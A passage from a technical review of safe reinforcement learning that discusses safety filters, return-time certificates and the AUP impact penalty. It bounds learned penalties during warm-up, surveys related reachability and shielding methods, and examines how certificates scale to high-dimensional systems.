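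One can avoid some of the bias by keeping track of who chose each action. *FAITH* (2026) trains its policy on the actions it proposed and the returns that followed after filtering, which treats the filter as part of the environment. Daneshmand and colleagues deal with the case where a recovery policy is in control for many steps. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's action probabilities, the recovery policy's and those of the dynamics. Only the agent's depend on its parameters θ, so the gradient of the expected return J is

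∇J = E[ r(τ) · Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where r(τ) is the return of the whole trajectory and the sum runs only over steps at which the agent was in control. A variant that treated recovery actions as the agent's own had 11 times as many falls on HalfCheetah and 5.2 times as many on Ant. The corrected gradient wasn't enough by itself, however. On Ant, the agent also had to imitate the recovery policy's actions, and only those from successful recoveries. Without this restriction, at most two runs in ten reached the target reward, compared with all ten for the full method.

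Data collected under a safety filter also contain few examples of what the filter prevents, and this affects any Q-function trained on them, including an auxiliary one. *FAITH* keeps old unsafe and near-boundary transitions so that its learned safety estimates don't deteriorate. This helps in a simulator, where the agent can fail first, but an agent that has always stayed inside a certified set has no unsafe transitions to keep.

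### Taking the filter away

Removing the filter once the impact penalty is accurate could be dangerous, because an agent that has never experienced the consequences of its unsafe proposals may keep making them. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), agents trained with one standard algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes after the filter was removed. The paper proposes training the policy to imitate a filtered controller as well as to earn reward. This eliminated collisions in the training setting, which had three agents, but with 16 agents, between 2% and 13% of episodes still had collisions.

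Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward equal to α times the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. With α = 1, the average return was 214 with the filter and 31 without it. With α = 10, it was 211 either way, so the stronger penalty largely removed the loss of performance without the filter. SOOPER instead ends simulated episodes when the cautious policy would take over, and gives the agent a pessimistic estimate of that policy's return from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover whenever it can do better safely.

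Keeping the filter is simpler. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to work with it and avoid unnecessary overrides. Even with a strong correction penalty, the drone policies of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues broke limits when they flew without the filter. A designer who wants to remove the filter after the warm-up therefore has to show that the new policy is safe without it, which an accurate impact penalty doesn't prove.

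## What a guaranteed return says about a penalty not yet learned

An agent that is guaranteed a way back to its starting state loses little by leaving, because after returning it can still earn whatever it could have earned from there. This holds for every reward, including auxiliary rewards whose Q-functions the agent has not begun to learn. A certificate that guarantees a return can therefore limit the true AUP penalty before training starts.

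### The cost of a detour

In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues prove the underlying fact as Proposition 1. Suppose that state s can reach state s′ with certainty within k steps, and that s′ can reach s in the same way. Then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the optimal values satisfy

| V(s) − V(s′) | ≤ (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

From s, the agent can travel to s′ and behave optimally from there. At worst it earns nothing on the way, and the delay multiplies everything it earns afterwards by at least γᵏ, so V(s) ≥ γᵏV(s′). Since V(s′) is at most 1/(1 − γ), it exceeds V(s) by at most the bound. The same argument holds with s and s′ swapped.

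The AUP penalty compares an action a with the no-op. If moves are deterministic and the auxiliary rewards depend only on the state, both choices earn the same immediate reward, which cancels:

| Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op) | = γ · | V(s_a) − V(s₀) |,

where s_a is the state after the action and s₀ the state after the no-op. Turner uses this form in his thesis and shows that an auxiliary reward adds at most 1 to the penalty if s_a and s₀ are one step apart. The version for k steps is derived here, by putting Proposition 1 into the same formula. If s_a and s₀ can each reach the other within k steps, each auxiliary reward adds at most

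γ(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

to the penalty. With no guarantee of return, the limit is γ/(1 − γ), or 249 at γ = 0.996. The table also gives the bound as a share of the limit at γ = 0.97, the discount factor in the SafeLife experiments.

| k | Bound at γ = 0.996 | Share of the limit | Share at γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 3.9% | 26% |
| 100 | 82 | 33% | 95% |
| 500 | 215 | 87% | over 99.9% |

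A round trip of 500 steps tells us almost nothing about the penalty. At γ = 0.97, neither does one of 100.

A short guaranteed return bounds the penalty tightly, even before the agent has learned it. A Q-table of identical entries gives every action a penalty of zero, and if k = 10, that zero is wrong by at most 9.8 per auxiliary reward. To guarantee the same accuracy from learned estimates, the 2Nε inequality would require every Q-value to be within 4.9 of the truth. The bound stays small after dividing by the scale, because V(s_a) is between γᵏ and γ⁻ᵏ times V(s₀). The true weighted penalty is therefore at most λ(γ⁻ᵏ − 1), as long as the true scale is positive. For k = 10 and λ = 0.67, this is 0.027, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

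How large is the loss from a real side effect on this scale? Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, compared an ordinary agent in the crate level with an AUP agent on 1,000 random reward functions. They scored each agent by what it earned in the first ten steps plus what it could still earn afterwards. The AUP agent did better on 78% of the functions, and its average advantage was 15.6, where the highest possible score is 250. So wedging the crate in the corner costs a typical random reward something like 16. The bound for k = 10 is below that, while the bound for k = 100 is five times higher. (The comparison is rough, since the bound describes the worst reward function and 15.6 is an average.)

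### The way back and the way out

A region of attraction supplies only half of the round trip. Say the agent left its home state h some m steps ago and is now at s, and the backup policy can bring it home from anywhere in the certified set within n steps. After taking action a, the agent can go home, repeat the m actions that first took it to s, and then choose the no-op. This brings it from s_a to s₀ in at most n + m + 1 steps. The trip from s₀ to s_a works the same way, so

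k = n + m + 1.

The bound is tight only if the agent stays close to home. For example, if the return time is the 44 steps calculated earlier from a decay rate, and the agent has travelled 44 steps from home, k is 89 and the bound is about 75, or 30% of the limit.

The bound applies only if both s_a and s₀ are in the certified set. Near the edge of the set, the no-op can lead outside it, as it does for a car on a highway. The no-op also leads outside the set in the gridworld with the off-switch, because it results in shutdown and no policy can return from there. The bound therefore doesn't limit the penalty for disabling the switch, which is desirable because that penalty ought to be large.

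A guaranteed path home from s gives V(s) ≥ γⁿV(h), even without a path from home to s. For any reward between 0 and 1, the agent has therefore lost at most (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) in value compared with its home state. Turner and colleagues apply this to the true reward, the one the designers would have written down if they had thought of everything. The limit holds even though nobody knows what that reward is. This seems more valuable than the bound on the penalty, since the penalty is only a stand-in for the true reward. Bounding the AUP penalty also requires the path from home to s, because AUP compares each action with the no-op and counts gains as well as losses.

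### Near misses and noise

Proposition 1 covers only an exact return to the same state. The agent can manage this in a gridworld, but in a continuous space it only gets close. To use the bound there, a designer has to choose smoother auxiliary rewards than the random ones in the gridworld experiments, which could be 0 in one state and 1 in its neighbour. If the optimal values for the smoother rewards change by at most L per unit of distance, an agent that ends its trip a distance d from the target loses at most a further L·d in each value.

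Repeating the outward path can increase the error. If each step can increase it by 10%, an error of 0.001 at home may grow to 0.066 after 44 steps. The agent can reduce the initial error by waiting longer at home, but the extra steps add to k.

If the travel time T is random, the bound still holds with the average travel time in place of k. This is because the factor γᵏ becomes the average of γ^T, which is never smaller than γ raised to the average of T. A chance of never arriving is more serious. If the agent arrives within k steps only with probability p, γᵏ becomes pγᵏ, and for k = 10 a value of p = 0.9 raises the bound from 9.8 to about 34. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) constructs sets from which an agent can return despite random transitions, and notes that the expected time to arrive is finite, but the penalty bound can't be computed without a value for that time.

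Disturbances affect the trip from home to s more than the trip back, because a backup policy reacts to them and a recorded list of actions does not. If a gust of wind helped the robot reach s, repeating its commands may never get it there again. The designer would then need a second policy with its own guarantee of reaching s from home.

### Earlier rules about getting back

Well before AUP, researchers defined safety as the ability to return. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an exploration policy safe if an agent recalled at a random time can get back to its home state with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so they solve a stricter problem in two steps. They first compute a return policy, with a deduction for uncertainty about the environment, and then the best exploration policy that keeps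 the return probability high enough.

A guaranteed return requires one return policy that works in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose the way back leads left in one possible environment and right in another. A way back exists in both, but the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and a wrong guess could strand it. A region of attraction for an uncertain model has to meet the same requirement.

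In the paper's main experiment, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so craters were easy to enter and hard to leave. Without a return constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater after reducing the entropy of its terrain model by 3,214. With a required return probability of 98%, the reduction was 7,680, and with 70% it was 35,975. The constraint helped the rover learn, although a designer would be unlikely to accept a 30% risk of losing it. With a required probability of 100%, the rover could not explore at all.

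Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version in which the agent must return within a fixed number of steps. This is close to what the penalty bound requires. But their probability is an average over recall times and possible environments, so it doesn't give a value of p for each state.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that is given the agent's deterministic transitions but has to learn which states are safe. The agent may enter a new state only if it can reach that state in one step from the current safe set and can return to the set through safe states, a property called returnability. To compute returnability, SafeMDP starts with the current safe set, adds every safe state from which some action leads into the set, and repeats. After n rounds, it has found every state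 from which the agent can return within n steps.

The initial safe set must also contain a path from each of its states to every other. As the set grows, every state in it can still reach every other, so Proposition 1 applies, with k as the length of the longest such trip. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses both conditions. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) instead plans paths that end somewhere in the safe set under every plausible model. This keeps the agent safe, but it doesn't bound the penalty unless the agent can also travel between the states of the set.

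*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) does not use a known model. It trains one policy to do the task and a second to undo it. Before each action, the program checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action, and if the value is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78%. On a simulated puck-pushing task, the agent eventually earned the same reward as a standard learner but needed half as many manual resets.

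The reset Q-function also has a warm-up period. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The layout of a place doesn't reveal the danger either. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) pairs each irreversible task with a reversible twin of identical geometry. In one pair, the only difference is whether the force that pulls the agent into a trap is stronger than the agent's own. A certificate prevents the first bad visit if the designer already knows a bound on such forces.

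*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines learned estimates of reversibility with an explicit rollback, and reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two test environments. Most of the benefit came from the rollback, and the paper leaves finding a real-world equivalent to future work.

### The crate

The crate level comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which deducts 5 points for leaving the crate against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner. The agent never observes these deductions. Suppose the designer computes the safe set as the states from which the agent can return to the starting state. This set excludes any state with the crate stuck in the corner. A rule against leaving the set depends only on how crates move, so it blocks the push into the corner from the first step of training, when every auxiliary Q-value may still be zero.

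The rule also blocks the safe route. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that the agent can push the crate back after moving it sideways, but then stands on the other side of it. The agent's position is part of the state, so the agent can never return to the starting state. Since the crate blocks the way to the goal, an agent under this rule can never finish the level.

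Krakovna and colleagues propose a graded measure instead. They define the reachability R(x; y) as the expected value of γ^T, where T is the number of steps that the best policy needs to get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability then penalizes the average loss over all states y,

average of max( R(x₀; y) − R(x; y), 0 ),

where x is the current state and x₀ a baseline, such as the state after a no-op. Both pushes make some states unreachable, but the push into the corner affects more of them, so it has the higher penalty. AUP can reproduce much of this measure if the designer gives it one auxiliary reward per state.

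A rule about returning to one state takes little enough computation to use on the first day, but it can't tell the two pushes apart. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that breaks a vase, which puts the starting state out of reach. A penalty based only on reaching that state does not increase if the agent breaks another 99 vases. Relative reachability can tell the pushes apart, but it needs a value for every pair of states. Someone has to compute these values from a model or, if the environment is too large for exact computation, the agent has to learn them, which brings back the warm-up problem.

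The designer could define home more loosely, as any state with the crate in its original cell, wherever the agent stands. This rule allows the sideways push and forbids the push into the corner. But the designer must then decide in advance that the crate's position matters and the agent's does not. The penalty bound also no longer follows, because the agent cannot get from one side of the crate to the other and still have the crate in its original cell.

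Alternatively, a person could approve the sideways push and make the resulting state the new home. That seems workable if irreversible steps are rare and easy to recognize in advance.

### Tasks that cannot be undone

Many tasks involve irreversible steps. Turner and colleagues write that an agent often cannot keep the initial state reachable, because the dynamics are irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette. A constraint that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state forbids breaking the eggs, however high the reward, while a penalty lets the agent weigh the loss against the reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) includes levels in which coins disappear when the agent collects them, so every successful run is irreversible. In the original AUP experiments, even reaching the goal in the crate level is irreversible,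 since it ends the episode.

The world also changes by itself. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' levels, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can't return to the starting state. Agents penalized for deviating from that state learned to take the sushi off the belt. A strict return rule would create the same incentive, so the definition of home has to leave out everything that would have changed without the agent.

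These objections matter less during the warm-up period than over the agent's whole lifetime. An agent still learning its penalty doesn't have to finish the omelette, although a rule against breaking eggs limits the data it can collect.

### What the state description leaves out

Suppose a certificate describes a household robot only by its position and velocity. If the robot knocks over a vase and drives back to its charging station, it has returned completely under the certificate. If the auxiliary rewards also depend only on position and velocity, the true AUP penalty for knocking over the vase is small and the bound is correct, even though the vase is still broken.

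If the auxiliary rewards depend on more than the certificate's state, the bound is wrong. In SafeLife they come from a compressed image of the agent's surroundings. A reward based on a camera image could depend on whether the vase is standing, and then two states with the same values for the certificate's variables can have different auxiliary values. The true penalty could be anything up to the limit of 249. A designer who wants to rely on the bound therefore has to include in the certificate's state everything that affects the auxiliary rewards, now or later. This is demanding because an impact penalty is most useful when it is sensitive to many variables, while certificates are easiest to compute for a few.

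In experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues, what counted as a return depended on which variables the reset reward included. For a running and a walking robot, the reward depended on the robot's distance from the origin, whether it was standing and how much effort it used, but not on its surroundings. For the pushing task, the reward also included the puck's distance from its starting point, so the agent had to put the puck back. Eysenbach and colleagues add that noisy sensors would make it hard to tell whether two states of a real robot are the same.

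A learned penalty can have similar blind spots. Turner and colleagues note that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary Q-values do not reflect. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP protects the agent's own options rather than anyone else's, and a guaranteed return has the same limitation. A robot that blocks a corridor for ten steps and then drives home has lost almost nothing by this measure, even if someone urgently needed to get through.

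## Learning the impact penalty from inside the certified set

A short guaranteed return limits how large the true penalty can be, but it doesn't show which of two actions has the larger penalty, so the agent still has to learn its auxiliary Q-functions. If a certificate confines the agent during training, all its experience comes from inside the certified set, which affects what the Q-functions converge to and how quickly.

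### The combined agent

An agent that used a certificate and an impact penalty together would repeat four steps:

1. The program uses the certificate to list the allowed actions. These keep the agent in the certified set under every model of the dynamics that still fits the data.
2. The agent takes the allowed action with the highest learned Q-value for R_AUP, the primary reward minus the penalty. On a small share of steps it takes a random allowed action instead.
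3. The program records the transition and updates one entry in each auxiliary Q-table and in the table for R_AUP.
4. The program adds the same transition to the data for the dynamics model. From time to time it computes a new certificate from the improved model, and the certified set grows.

No published system appears to do all of this. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its program updates a model, a shield and a Q-table from the same data, but it has no impact penalty. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) learns Q-values only from trajectories inside a safe set. It also has no impact penalty, and its safe set does not grow.

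Enlarging the certified set and learning the penalty require different data. To enlarge the set, the agent should go where the model is most uncertain, which is often near the edge. But to learn the penalty, it has to try every allowed action, including the no-op, many times in every state. A penalty that works also discourages the agent from changing its environment much, so the model gets less new data.

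### Values of policies that stay inside

Oh and colleagues prove that standard learning algorithms still converge under a safety filter. Their proof works for any bounded reward, so it covers auxiliary rewards too. Each auxiliary Q-function converges to a restricted version, which gives the most the agent could earn with a policy that never leaves the certified set.

Suppose a robot's certified set covers a workshop but not the corridor outside. The workshop door is about to lock itself, and one auxiliary reward is high in the corridor. The true Q-value for this reward is 100 if the robot wedges the door open and 60 if it does nothing, because it can then reach the corridor only by a long detour. The true penalty for wedging the door is therefore 40. But both routes leave the certified set, and inside the set the robot can get a return of 40 whether or not the door is open. Q-learning converges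 to 40 for both actions, so the learned penalty is 0, however much data the robot collects in the workshop.

The restriction can also make the learned penalty too large. If an action and the no-op both have a true value of 100 but restricted values of 40 and 90, the agent learns a penalty of 50 when the true penalty is 0. Restricted values are never higher than true ones, so if the restriction lowers each Q-value by at most D, each auxiliary reward's share of the penalty is off by at most D.

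A guaranteed round trip inside the set limits this error further, because the return-time bound applies to both the true penalty and the restricted one. At γ = 0.996, a true penalty of 40 is possible only if the trip takes at least 44 steps in one direction. A barrier certificate doesn't guarantee a return, so it doesn't rule out larger errors.

A penalty of 0 may be wrong, because AUP is supposed to preserve the robot's ability to pursue a goal that the designers may specify later, and that goal could well involve the corridor. A penalty of 0 would make sense if the robot were never going to leave the workshop, since the door would then make no difference to what it can achieve.

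Near the edge of the set, the filter may block the no-op, which causes another distortion. If the filter replaces standing still with a step back, the entry for the no-op converges to the value of the step back. The penalty then measures every action against the step back, so the step back itself appears to have no impact. A designer could keep the baseline consistent by using the backup policy's action everywhere, but the penalty would then measure impact relative to the backup policy rather than to inaction.

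Blocking actions can also distort the learned values of allowed ones. Lim and colleagues trained an agent on FrozenLake, a 16-state gridworld with holes in the ice. The agent never entered a hole, so the Q-values of the unsafe state–action pairs stayed at zero. This is harmless when Q-values are stored in a table and rewards are never negative, because a zero cannot raise the maximum in the Q-learning update. But a neural network estimates a value for every action, and the maximum tends to select untried actions whose values are too high. The update then spreads the error to states inside the set.

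Lim and colleagues deal with this by replacing the maximum over next actions with

τ · ln Σ π_b(a′ | s′) exp( Q(s′, a′)/τ ),

where π_b is a slightly smoothed version of the safe policy that collected the data and τ > 0 is a setting. An action that π_b takes with probability p counts as if its Q-value were lower by τ · ln(1/p), which is 6.9τ for p = 0.001. On a simulated cart-pole, the learned values were close to the returns the agent actually earned in four of six settings. They were not in the other two, probably because the program had estimated π_b poorly from recorded data.

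The drawback of this remedy for an impact penalty is that the Q-values would describe what the agent could earn while acting much like π_b, but AUP is about the most it could earn. With a certificate, a simpler solution is to take the maximum only over allowed actions.

### When the set grows

Oh and colleagues assume that the filter never changes. When the certified set grows, more policies become available, so the restricted values can rise but not fall. In the workshop example, certifying the corridor and the detour raises them from 40 and 40 to 100 and 60, and the correct penalty rises from 0 to 40. If the robot wedged the door before that, it received no penalty.

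The learned penalty doesn't move smoothly to its new value either. Q-learning carries a new reward back only one state per visit. If the reward lies at the end of a 44-step route, the entry for the first step doesn't change until the agent has walked the route 44 times. The entries for the two actions will probably not reach their new values at the same time. If the entry for wedging the door reaches 100 while the entry for the no-op is still at 40, the penalty is temporarily 60. If the no-op entry reaches 60 first, the penalty is 20. The Q-function for R_AUP also has to adjust to these changes, since the penalty is part of its reward. Once the set stops growing, the convergence results apply to the final set.

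Brorholt and colleagues studied how a changing shield affects ordinary Q-learning in five environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. In these environments, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The default shield allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 95%, even under the worst transition probabilities within the estimated intervals. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest. The program recomputes it every 1,000 episodes.

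In three of the five environments, the reward fell after the shield changed and then recovered as the policy adapted. Brorholt and colleagues explain that after the first update the agent "effectively experiences a different environment."

Less frequent updates give the agent more time to adapt, but they don't always raise the reward. In an environment where an ant has to get round a predator, updating every 2,000 episodes instead of every 250 raised the final reward from −10.74 to 6.06 and cut the chance of an unsafe episode from 9.7% to 4.0%. In another environment, with several goals and holes to avoid, the same change lowered the reward from 78.71 to 57.93, though it also cut the chance of an unsafe episode from 5.4% to 3.6%.

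The shield can also allow more actions as the backup policy improves. *RECREG* (2026) does this while training a task policy and a backup policy at the same time. The target for an impact penalty learned under such a shield would change even if the dynamics model stayed the same.

SafeLife's schedule, which freezes the auxiliary Q-network after a million steps, would need changes to work here. A frozen network keeps the values it learned in the certified set where it was trained, so the designer would have to retrain it, with a new warm-up period, after each large expansion of that set.

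### How long the warm-up lasts

The convergence theorem for AUP gives no rate, but there are rates for Q-learning itself. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, consider a finite environment with |S| states, at least two actions (|A| in total) and rewards between 0 and 1. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors,

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples are enough to estimate every Q-value to within ε, for ε below 1. They also construct an environment with only four states and two actions in which Q-learning needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) rounds of updates, so a better analysis could not remove the fourth power. With a single action the power is 3. The extra factor comes from the maximum in the update, which tends to select overestimated values. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then compute the Q-values from them also need only the third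 power.

| Discount factor | (1 − γ)⁻⁴, Q-learning | (1 − γ)⁻³, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (SafeLife) | 1.2 million | 37,000 |
| 0.996 (AUP gridworlds) | 3.9 billion | 15.6 million |

These figures must still be multiplied by |S||A|/ε². A gridworld with 50 states and five actions has 250 state–action pairs, so at γ = 0.996 and an accuracy ε of about 1, the formula gives roughly a trillion samples. With 30 auxiliary rewards, the 2Nε bound guarantees the penalty to within 1 when ε = 1/60, which multiplies the number of samples by 3,600. The 30 Q-functions can share the same samples.

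The gridworld agents of Turner and colleagues took at most 120,000 steps in all. They needed so few because their environments were deterministic, so one observation of each transition was enough. The formula covers the worst case over random environments, which makes it a poor forecast for a simple gridworld. But a designer who wants a guarantee in a noisy environment without further assumptions has to rely on it.

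Lowering γ shortens the warm-up but changes the penalty. Turner and colleagues found that ordinary movement incurred a high penalty at low γ, because the auxiliary Q-values then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings.

A certified set reduces the number of samples needed because only the state–action pairs inside it count. If the set contains a tenth of all pairs, the formula gives a tenth as many samples. But the formula assumes a simulator that supplies a sample for every pair in each round. A real agent has to travel to each state, and it learns slowest about the pairs it visits least. For data from a single trajectory, Li and colleagues obtain the same fourth-power dependence on 1/(1 − γ).

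The combined agent could do better by computing its auxiliary Q-values from the model it already needs for the certificate. The third power would then apply, which is 250 times smaller at γ = 0.996. Like the return-time bound, this works only if the model includes everything that affects the auxiliary rewards.

Neural networks have no comparable formula, and the best evidence is SafeLife's hyperparameter sweep. Turner and colleagues compared auxiliary rewards built from 1, 4, 16 and 64 dimensions. Rewards with more dimensions were harder to learn and tended to go with more side effects, but they trained every auxiliary Q-network for one million steps, so a longer warm-up might have helped the higher-dimensional ones. The exception was the 16-dimensional version, which showed promise of considerably reducing side effects without losing reward when every episode took place in a new environment.

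### Pessimistic penalties

If the penalty may be too low during the warm-up, the designer can deliberately set it too high. Suppose each estimate Q̂ᵢ(s, a) comes with an error bound eᵢ(s, a). The true difference between the action and the no-op is then at most

| Q̂ᵢ(s, a) − Q̂ᵢ(s, no-op) | + eᵢ(s, a) + eᵢ(s, no-op).

Summing this over the auxiliary rewards gives a penalty that is never too low as long as the error bounds hold. It works from the first step, when every estimate is the same, so the ordinary penalty is zero. The no-op still has zero penalty.

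Such a penalty can stop the agent from learning. Suppose that γ = 0.996 and every auxiliary reward is 0.5 in the current state. The agent has found that the no-op leaves the state unchanged, so doing nothing forever earns 125, and the no-op's Q-value is at least that. It could be as high as 249.5, because some untried action might lead to a reward of 1 at every later step. An untried action could have any Q-value from 0.5 to 249.5. The pessimistic penalty for trying it is therefore 249 per auxiliary reward, the largest possible value, and it stays at 249 however long the agent waits.

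If the designer also uses the lowest possible scale, 125 per auxiliary reward, the weighted penalty at λ = 0.67 is about 1.3, which is more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent therefore keeps choosing the no-op and never collects the data that would lower the penalty.

Brorholt and colleagues met the same problem with their shield, which blocked many safe actions early in training because it had too little data about them. On 5% of steps, they therefore choose a random action from all actions, including those the shield would block, which gives up the shield's protection on those steps. In the combined agent, random actions can ignore the penalty and still obey the certificate. Impacts inside the certified set then go unpenalized on those steps, so this is reasonable only if the designer has chosen the set so that such impacts are tolerable.

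A short return time can also let the agent explore, because the return-time bound can cap the pessimistic penalty. If the return trip takes at most 10 steps in each direction, the cap is the 0.027 per step calculated earlier, which is low enough for the agent to explore. At 100 steps, the cap is 0.33 per step, and the total penalty for a four-step route to the goal could exceed the goal's value.

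Deep reinforcement learning rarely has a proven error bound for each Q-value, so researchers use substitutes. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of failure after each action. An extra term in the training loss raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. Unfamiliar actions therefore tend to look more dangerous than they are. The agent draws actions from its policy until one has an estimate below a threshold. If none of 100 draws qualifies, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

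On five simulated robot tasks, this approach reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Stricter thresholds led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with the permitted failure probability set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times because the critic, which learns partly from those failures, was inaccurate early in training.

Other methods train several critics and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the critics' highest cost estimate, so that a single low estimate cannot make an action look safe, and describes this as a heuristic. *BCPPO* (2026) adds a penalty based on how far the critics disagree and states that this is not a safety guarantee. Critics can all be wrong and still agree, as when several Q-tables start at zero and the agent has not yet learned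 anything. SOOPER's proof avoids this problem by assuming valid error bands, and SOOPER's cautious policy keeps the agent moving when the pessimistic estimate is too high.

### Adjusting the weight after observed harm

Instead of estimating the error in the penalty, a designer can adjust the penalty's weight λ after observing harm, as Overman and Bayati do for AUP-style penalties. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, introduced the rule they use. After each step, someone or something reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the program updates

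λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α),

where α is the target for the average loss and η is a step size. (Their theory uses the opposite sign, with larger λ meaning bolder decisions.) With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless steps to cancel one harmful step.

The guarantee requires a threshold λ_safe above which the agent does no harm, for instance because it always chooses a safe baseline action. Adding up the updates over t steps gives

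total loss = αt + (λ_{t+1} − λ₁)/η.

Once λ passes λ_safe there are no more losses, so λ falls again. It can therefore never exceed λ_safe + η, and the average loss is at most

α + ( (λ_safe − λ₁)/η + 1 ) / t.

With a threshold of 2 and a starting value of 0, the bound is 0.05 + 21/t, which is 0.26 after 100 steps and 0.071 after 1,000. The bound holds regardless of how the environment produces the states or losses, even if the agent chooses its own data and the certified set keeps growing.

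The agent may do a lot of harm before the bound becomes small. In the example, the first 22 steps could all be harmful without violating the bound. Starting at λ = 2 reduces the bound after 100 steps to 0.06. With this starting value, the agent does nothing at first, but λ falls by 0.005 with every harmless step, so the agent eventually starts acting. It does so because time has passed, not because its Q-values have improved.

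A larger step size also tightens the bound. With η = 1 and λ starting at 0, the bound is 0.08 after 100 steps, but a single harmful step then raises λ by 0.95. In simulations by Lekeufack and colleagues using recorded pedestrian data, a robot crossing a busy area avoided collisions only if the step size was large enough for it to adapt quickly to people nearby.

Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D steps in observing losses adds at most D/t to the bound after t steps. Delays matter for side effects, which may be discovered long after the action that caused them. With D = 100, the bound after 1,000 steps rises from 0.071 to 0.171.

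The rule has two requirements that are hard to meet during the warm-up. Someone has to observe the losses, but people cannot report a side effect they do not recognize as harmful. A finite threshold also has to exist, and none does while a harmful action still has a learned penalty of zero. A certificate can help with the baseline, because the agent can fall back on the backup policy where the no-op is dangerous.

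Like any limit on average loss, the rule does not rule out a single catastrophe, because one catastrophe adds only 0.001 to the average over 1,000 steps. In the combined agent, the certificate would have to prevent catastrophes, and the rule could limit the rate of smaller harms inside the set.

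## Where high-dimensional learned dynamics break the certificates

The largest complete proof that a learned neural controller returns a system to rest covered four state variables and took 21 hours. Many agents have far more variables and also have to learn their dynamics. A proof can then take too long to compute, or it can be correct for the model but wrong for the real system. The second problem is more dangerous because nothing in the proof reveals the mistake, whereas a designer whose computation runs out of time knows there is no certificate.

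### How the cost grows

A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10⁴ cells in two dimensions and 10²⁴ in twelve, the number of dimensions of the quadrotor that Li and colleagues could not verify. At a billion cells per second, checking the larger grid would take about 32 million years. A barrier's main condition applies only on the surface B = 0, but a surface that crosses the whole region still passes through about 10²² cells.

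The set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues splits the region only where necessary. For a fixed number of pieces covering the surface, the computation needed for one training pass grows polynomially with the dimension. But in their tests, more complicated dynamics tended to need more pieces.

Sum-of-squares programs also grow polynomially with the number of variables, though quickly. For a polynomial of degree 6 in n variables, the vector z lists all monomials up to degree 3, so the matrix Q has (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 rows.

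| State variables | Grid cells | Rows of Q | Independent entries of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10 | 55 |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 455 | 103,740 |
| 50 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 23,426 | 274 million |

In 50 dimensions, storing Q once takes about 4.4 gigabytes, and a standard solver has to factorise matrices of that size again and again.

The scenario bound for random sampling does not contain the dimension, so it does not by itself imply this growth. But extending that bound to every state using a Lipschitz constant, as described earlier, requires the designer to make ε smaller than the share of the region inside any ball of radius r.

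In an n-dimensional cube with sides of 1, a ball of radius r = 0.1 covers the smallest share of the cube when it is centred on a corner, because only 1/2ⁿ of the ball lies inside. In two dimensions, this share is 0.8%, and the scenario formula requires about 8,600 samples with 20 parameters and β = 10⁻⁶. In twelve dimensions, the share falls to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the formula requires 2 × 10¹⁷ samples.

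### Monotone systems

All these counts assume that the designer knows nothing useful about how the variables interact. Alavi and colleagues certify much larger systems by assuming that they are monotone, which means that raising a state variable or an input never lowers any state variable at the next step. In their model of freeway traffic, extra cars on one stretch never reduce the later number of cars on any stretch. The unsafe set also has to contain every state above an unsafe one, as it does when "unsafe" means that some stretch is too crowded.

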